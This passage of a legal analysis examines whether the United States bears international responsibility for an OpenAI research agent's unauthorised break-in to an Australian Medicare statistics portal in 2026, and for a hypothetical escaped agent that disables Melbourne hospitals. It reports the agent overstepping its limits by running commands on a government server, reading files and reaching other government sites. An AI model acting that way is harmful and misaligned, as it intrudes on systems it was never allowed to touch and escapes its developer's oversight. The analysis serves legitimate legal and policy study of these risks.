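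The negotiators would also have to decide who pays for the damage. The space rule would give governments the stronger incentive, but at the earlier rate of $13 million per death, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion, more than twice what the US government collects in a year. The United States would probably not accept that liability and might be unable to pay it. It could more easily accept the seabed rule, under which a careful government would owe nothing and most victims would go uncompensated.

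## The OpenAI breach of an Australian government site: what one state owes another

No treaty requires the United States to supervise its AI developers. If an American company's AI harms another country, that country has to rely on the general rules about what states owe one another. Those rules became relevant to Australia in September 2026, when it learned that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a government website.

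### From June to November

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI was using an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a portal that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme.

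OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while reviewing old test records after the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 84 days before OpenAI told Australia, including 54 before the company noticed the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Stone points out that OpenAI had about 75 employees in Australia and a lobbying firm, so it could easily have phoned somebody.

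OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told Information Age that the model had also accessed aggregate health statistics (*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The portal was separate from the systems that hold patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there had been no "broader compromises" to the country's network (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026).

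Much of this account depends on OpenAI's own records. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company hadn't sent the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites.

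Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September and called it "fundamentally unacceptable," according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Within days OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that its models had accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to." The company also promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

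On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking mandatory safety rules or reporting incidents too slowly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. One is to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply to a developer that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model's harmful conduct.

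Australia aimed all these measures at AI companies. It could have a separate complaint against the United States if the breach counts as an act of the United States, or if the United States should have prevented it.

### Whether the breach was an American act

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They aren't a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law. A state commits a wrong under the articles if some conduct is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes. The main ways to attribute conduct to a state are these:

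- A part of the government did it. This includes the government of a federation's member, such as Delaware.
- A person or company did it while exercising official authority that the law had given them, as a private prison operator does.
- Somebody did it on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The state later acknowledged the conduct and adopted it as its own.

OpenAI isn't part of the US government, and no law gives it official authority to collect Australian statistics. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion. OpenAI sells services to the US military, but a contract for one job doesn't put the rest of a company's work under government control.

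The test for control is demanding. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court still didn't attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States has far less influence over OpenAI's internal tests than it had over the contras.

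The United States is also unlikely to adopt the breach as its own act. When Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the court did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but it did attribute the occupation to Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and the authorities kept the hostages there. The White House would have to endorse the Medicare breach in a similar way, and defending OpenAI wouldn't be enough.

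According to the commission's commentary on the articles, a company's conduct can't be attributed to a state just because the state established the company, even by a special law. OpenAI's Delaware charter therefore doesn't make the breach an act of Delaware or of the United States.

The breach is probably not an act of the United States, because a private company ran the agent for its own purposes. The agent's independence matters less. If the National Security Agency had been running the same test, the United States could not have avoided responsibility by arguing that nobody told the agent to hack anything. A government agency's conduct counts as the state's even when it exceeds its instructions, and the articles have no general requirement of intent.

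### From a smelter to the climate

A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm that someone else causes. In the best-known early case, the United States was the victim. Sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal held that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country. The tribunal limited this rule to cases "of serious consequence" with clear and convincing evidence of injury. Canada paid $428,000 in all, and the tribunal set limits on the smelter's emissions.

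Canada had already accepted responsibility for any damage the tribunal found, so the arbitrators didn't have to answer the objection that the smelter was a private business. They found few international precedents, so they drew on US Supreme Court cases in which one American state had complained about pollution from another.

*Corfu Channel* (1949) extended the idea beyond pollution. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines, yet it didn't warn the ships. The court said a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

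The court also said that a state's control over its territory doesn't prove that it knew what was happening there. But that control can stop a foreign victim from getting direct proof, so the victim may rely more freely on inferences from the facts. Australia would need to rely on such inferences, because the records of what the agent did, and of who knew about it, are mostly in the United States.

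*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned two mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina, one of which had opened. The court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities in its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. The state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and supervise private operators. It must also assess the environmental impact before a project that might cause significant harm across a border. Uruguay lost on procedure because it had authorised the mills without going through the notification process in its treaty with Argentina. Argentina did not prove that the open mill had caused harmful pollution, so Uruguay owed no compensation and the mill kept running.

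The court brought these strands together in its unanimous advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. It confirmed that customary law obliges every state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. The required level of care rises with the probability and severity of the harm. It also depends on several other factors:

- what scientists know about the danger, and what technology can do about it
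- international rules and standards on the subject
- the state's capabilities, so that a rich country has to do more than a poor one
- the need for precaution where the science is uncertain

The state must assess the risk, adopt rules and enforce them. In some circumstances it must also notify and consult the countries that might be harmed. Because climate change is so dangerous, the court called the standard for preventing it "stringent."

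Some governments had argued that they were not responsible for what private companies emit. The court replied that a state can break international law by failing to regulate private emissions under its jurisdiction. The wrong is the state's own failure, so nobody has to attribute the companies' conduct to it. Australia could make the same argument about OpenAI without claiming that the breach was an act of the United States.

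The climate opinion was about the environment, so applying it to AI would extend it. The rule in *Corfu Channel* is not limited to the environment, but it covers only what a state knowingly allows. A second set of articles that the International Law Commission finished in 2001, on hazardous activities, helps Australia by counting a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk that states must try to prevent. The company in the earlier example, with its small yearly chance of killing 10,000 people, would plausibly qualify. But the articles also hinder Australia, because they apply only to activities that might cause harm through their "physical consequences," such as smoke, flooding or radiation, and reading a file on a server in Canberra has hardly any.

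### The dispute over cyberspace

Governments disagree about whether the duty in *Corfu Channel* applies to acts carried out by computer. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the UN that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for wrongful acts of this kind. They listed this as a voluntary norm, which left open whether international law already required it.

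France and the Netherlands said in 2019 that a state's duty of due diligence applies online, and Germany and Japan took the same position in 2021. The European Union's members and the African Union endorsed the duty in separate statements in 2024. They reason that existing international law applies online, so a state's general duties concerning its territory apply there too, without a new rule for each technology.

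The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found enough evidence that states treat due diligence as a general legal obligation. Britain and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts about a specific duty in cyberspace, and Israel has said that the 2015 norm is only voluntary. On this view, governments would not have called the norm voluntary if they thought the law already bound them. Another objection is that a duty to know about every attack that passes through a country's networks could push governments into watching all their citizens' traffic.

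That worry justifies limiting the duty more than rejecting it. A government could find out whether OpenAI was monitoring its own tests by asking the company, without reading anyone's private emails.

Australia's position is between the two camps. It has said that if a state knows about an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory and can stop it, the state should take reasonable steps to end the harmful activity. But it chose "should" rather than "must," and added that no state can be expected to prevent all malicious use of the computers in its territory. The American government could cite that statement in responding to Australia.

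Even supporters of a duty mostly have in mind a state that lets an attack continue. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law by a group of lawyers whom NATO's cyber defence centre invited, says that due diligence applies in cyberspace. It says that a state could be in breach if it should have known about an operation, but only if the consequences for the other state were serious, and it rejects a general duty to take preventive measures. On that version, the United States owed Australia nothing over the Medicare portal, because the break-in had finished weeks before even OpenAI knew about it. The climate opinion requires a state to act before the harm occurs, and it is uncertain which approach a court would follow for AI.

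### Applying the duty to the breach

If a court did apply a duty of prevention like the one in the climate opinion, it would look at what the United States knew, what it could have done, what it did, and how serious the harm was.

No public evidence suggests that an American official knew about this agent in June, but officials did have general warnings. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Australian prime minister's department, says that incidents of this kind "were warnings months ago." However, the attack on Hugging Face, which publicly showed how badly a test could go wrong, came after the Medicare breach.

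The United States had more capacity to act than any other country, because Congress can regulate OpenAI. A Commerce Department centre also had a voluntary 2024 agreement to test the company's models.

The breach probably didn't cause "significant" harm, which international lawyers usually define as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. It involved a list of file names and some aggregate statistics, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. Australia had to pay for an investigation, but officials couldn't tell Stone how much it cost when he asked.

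If the breach had been attributable to the United States, Australia might not have needed to show the significant harm required for a claim that a state failed to control a private company. After the explosions in *Corfu Channel*, Britain swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, and the court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty even though it harmed nobody. Australia could have made a similar complaint if the National Security Agency had broken into the Medicare portal, although states also disagree about whether every intrusion into a foreign computer violates sovereignty.

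US federal law already made it a crime to break into computers on purpose, but no federal statute required AI developers to isolate or monitor agents under test. President Trump's 2025 order to challenge state AI laws also doesn't look like the conduct of a government using all the means at its disposal.

The United States therefore did little, although it could have done a lot. But it probably didn't breach a duty to Australia in June, because the harm was slight and officials had no specific warning.

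In a worse, hypothetical case, OpenAI reports to the Commerce Department in March 2027 that agents under test have twice got into hospital networks and could have shut them down. The department files the report, and neither it nor Congress acts. In September another agent escapes and disables several hospitals and the ambulance dispatch system in Melbourne, and 60 patients die.

| | Medicare portal, June 2026 | Melbourne hospitals, September 2027 |
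|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | General warnings about AI and hacking | A report of two similar escapes |
| Capacity | Very high | Very high |
| Seriousness | Minor | 60 deaths |
| Measures taken | Few | Few, despite the report |
| Probable result under a duty to prevent | No breach | Breach |

The government's capacity is the same in both cases, and OpenAI's conduct still wouldn't be attributable to the state, since 60 deaths wouldn't make the company part of it. But the government's knowledge and the seriousness of the harm differ, which makes the same lack of federal rules much harder to defend. The physical harm would also bring the case closer to the commission's articles on hazardous activities, although the agent would have caused it through the hospitals' computers.

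The United States could answer that it had weighed the options and decided that regulation would do more harm than good. Due diligence allows states to make such judgments, but a government that received a report about hospitals and never considered it has a weaker defense.

A victim state has a harder case against the developer's home state when a criminal misuses a model than when an agent escapes. Suppose a man in Sydney uses an American model to plan a gas attack on a concert hall there. The fumes from Trail damaged crops in Washington State without anyone there having to act, whereas this attack depends on a decision by a man in Sydney, whom Australia's police are much better placed to stop. The United States could still be at fault if it knew that the model had no working safeguards against such requests and let it stay on sale. But it could argue that the attack came from Australia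 and that its own territory was the source only of some advice.

Australia might have one claim even about the June breach. Albania's main failure in *Corfu Channel* was that it didn't warn the ships. If American officials learned about the Medicare breach in August and said nothing while OpenAI waited another 30 days, Australia could complain that they had failed to pass on a warning, which would have taken only a phone call. Nothing public shows that they knew. The slight harm would be a problem for this claim too, although other hackers could have exploited the flaw in the portal in the meantime.

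### Incorporation without territory or control

OpenAI is incorporated, managed and mostly staffed in the United States, so Australia would not need to rely on its place of incorporation alone to link it to that country. A harder case is a company incorporated in Delaware whose managers, engineers and computers are all in Singapore. If one of its AI agents attacked hospitals in Melbourne, Singapore would be the obvious country to blame, but it is less clear whether the United States would share the blame.

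The argument that the duty would cover companies' activities abroad starts from its wording, which includes activities under a state's "jurisdiction or control" as well as those in its territory. International law lets a state regulate its own companies abroad, and the United States often does. Since 1977, for example, it has prohibited American companies from bribing foreign officials anywhere in the world. General Comment 36 and the duties of states that sponsor seabed miners also suggest that states are responsible for their companies' work abroad.

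But having this power doesn't oblige a state to use it. The UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) say in their commentary that human rights law generally neither requires states to regulate what their companies do abroad nor forbids it. The cases on cross-border harm have also concerned the duties of the state where the activity took place. The mill that Argentina complained about belonged to a Finnish group, but Argentina sued Uruguay, where the mill stood, rather than Finland.

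Incorporation alone therefore supports a limited duty at most. Because due diligence depends on capacity, the United States could only be expected to legislate from a distance, for example by requiring the company to report dangerous test results or making its directors answerable for them. It couldn't be expected to inspect a laboratory it had no right to enter. Singapore could inspect the laboratory, so it would owe much more. By the same reasoning, China would owe more than Britain for what Alibaba does.

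In any of these cases, the defendant would be the United States rather than Delaware, because other nations deal with the country as a whole. In *LaGrand* (2001), the International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to keep a German citizen alive while his case was pending, and held it responsible when Arizona executed him. The federal government had said it had little power to stop Arizona. The United States likewise could not excuse itself to Australia by saying that company charters are Delaware's responsibility or that California should have passed a better law.

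### Where Australia could bring a claim

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states consent. Australia accepts its jurisdiction in advance for many disputes, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, while it was losing the case Nicaragua brought over the contras. No treaty between the two countries obviously covers a claim about AI, so the United States would have to agree to be sued. Canada agreed to arbitration in *Trail Smelter*, but that dispute involved only one smelter and modest damages.

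A judgment might not help much anyway. The UN Security Council can enforce the court's judgments, but in 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the judgment Nicaragua had won against it. The court awarded Britain about £844,000 for the ships damaged in the Corfu Channel, but Albania didn't pay until the 1990s.

Suing the United States in Australian courts would be no easier. A 1985 Australian statute gives foreign states immunity from most lawsuits, with an exception for deaths and injuries caused by something done, or not done, in Australia. Any failure by American officials to regulate OpenAI would have happened in Washington, so relatives of the patients in Melbourne would probably lose. They could sue OpenAI, which has no such immunity.

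Another route doesn't require the consent of the United States. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 300,000 people. An opinion on what states must do about AI developers wouldn't bind the United States or award damages, but it could settle whether the duty to prevent harm extends beyond the environment to AI.

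### What Australia could prove

Even if a court were willing to hear the case, Australia would have to show that its losses resulted from the United States' failure to do something it should have done. Bosnia couldn't show this kind of link in the Srebrenica case, so it got no compensation.

The court was more generous in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million over a war that began in 1998. Ugandan troops had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri, where other armed groups also attacked civilians. The court presumed that Uganda's lack of vigilance had caused the injuries there unless Uganda could prove otherwise. But an occupying power has unusually strict duties, and the United States is not in that position towards OpenAI.

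Causation would be easier to prove for an escaped agent than for a criminal's misuse of a model. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. If federal law had required developers to do that in dangerous tests, the agent in the Melbourne example could not have reached the hospitals. Restrictions on one model might not stop someone who wants to build a weapon, because he can try a different model.

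The June breach is a less clear case, because an agent researching medical spending has an ordinary reason to be online. A law would have had to require better monitoring, and Australia would need to show that someone watching the agent would have stopped it in time. A reporting law would have made a smaller difference, because it would have shortened the delay without keeping the agent out. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of discovering the breach, the 30-day wait would have been three days, and the total delay would have been 57 days instead of 84.

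### Acting without a court

A government that can't sue can still protest or take unfriendly steps that are legal anyway. For example, Australia could stop buying OpenAI's products or keep them off government computers without showing that the United States broke any rule.

Countermeasures are riskier. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation, but that a state may take to make another state comply with the law. It must be proportionate to the other state's wrong, and it is lawful only if that state did commit one. If Australia took countermeasures over the Medicare breach and a tribunal later found that the United States had done nothing wrong, Australia would itself have broken international law.

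In an emergency, a state can sometimes plead necessity, whether or not anyone else is at fault. If an agent were shutting down hospitals in Melbourne and nobody in the United States would stop it, Australia might be justified in disabling the computer running it. The plea can't justify serious harm to another state's essential interests, and it is available only when a state has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The breach of a statistics portal clearly didn't meet that standard.

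Australia also depends on the United States for its defence, which makes a public dispute risky. Albanese took his complaint to Sam Altman, and his government is now relying on its own laws. But Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that an AI agent can't have intent or knowledge in law, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company behind it did, which would be very difficult if the agent did something nobody had foreseen. The proposed "failure to prevent" offence would avoid this problem because it would depend on whether the developer had taken reasonable steps.

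OpenAI has staff and customers in Australia, so a regulator in Canberra could fine it for hiding an incident, but the regulator couldn't inspect its laboratory in San Francisco. The PM&C review recommends that Australia keep encouraging frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in the country to "maximise leverage" over them. Australian officials could inspect a developer's laboratory if it were in Sydney.
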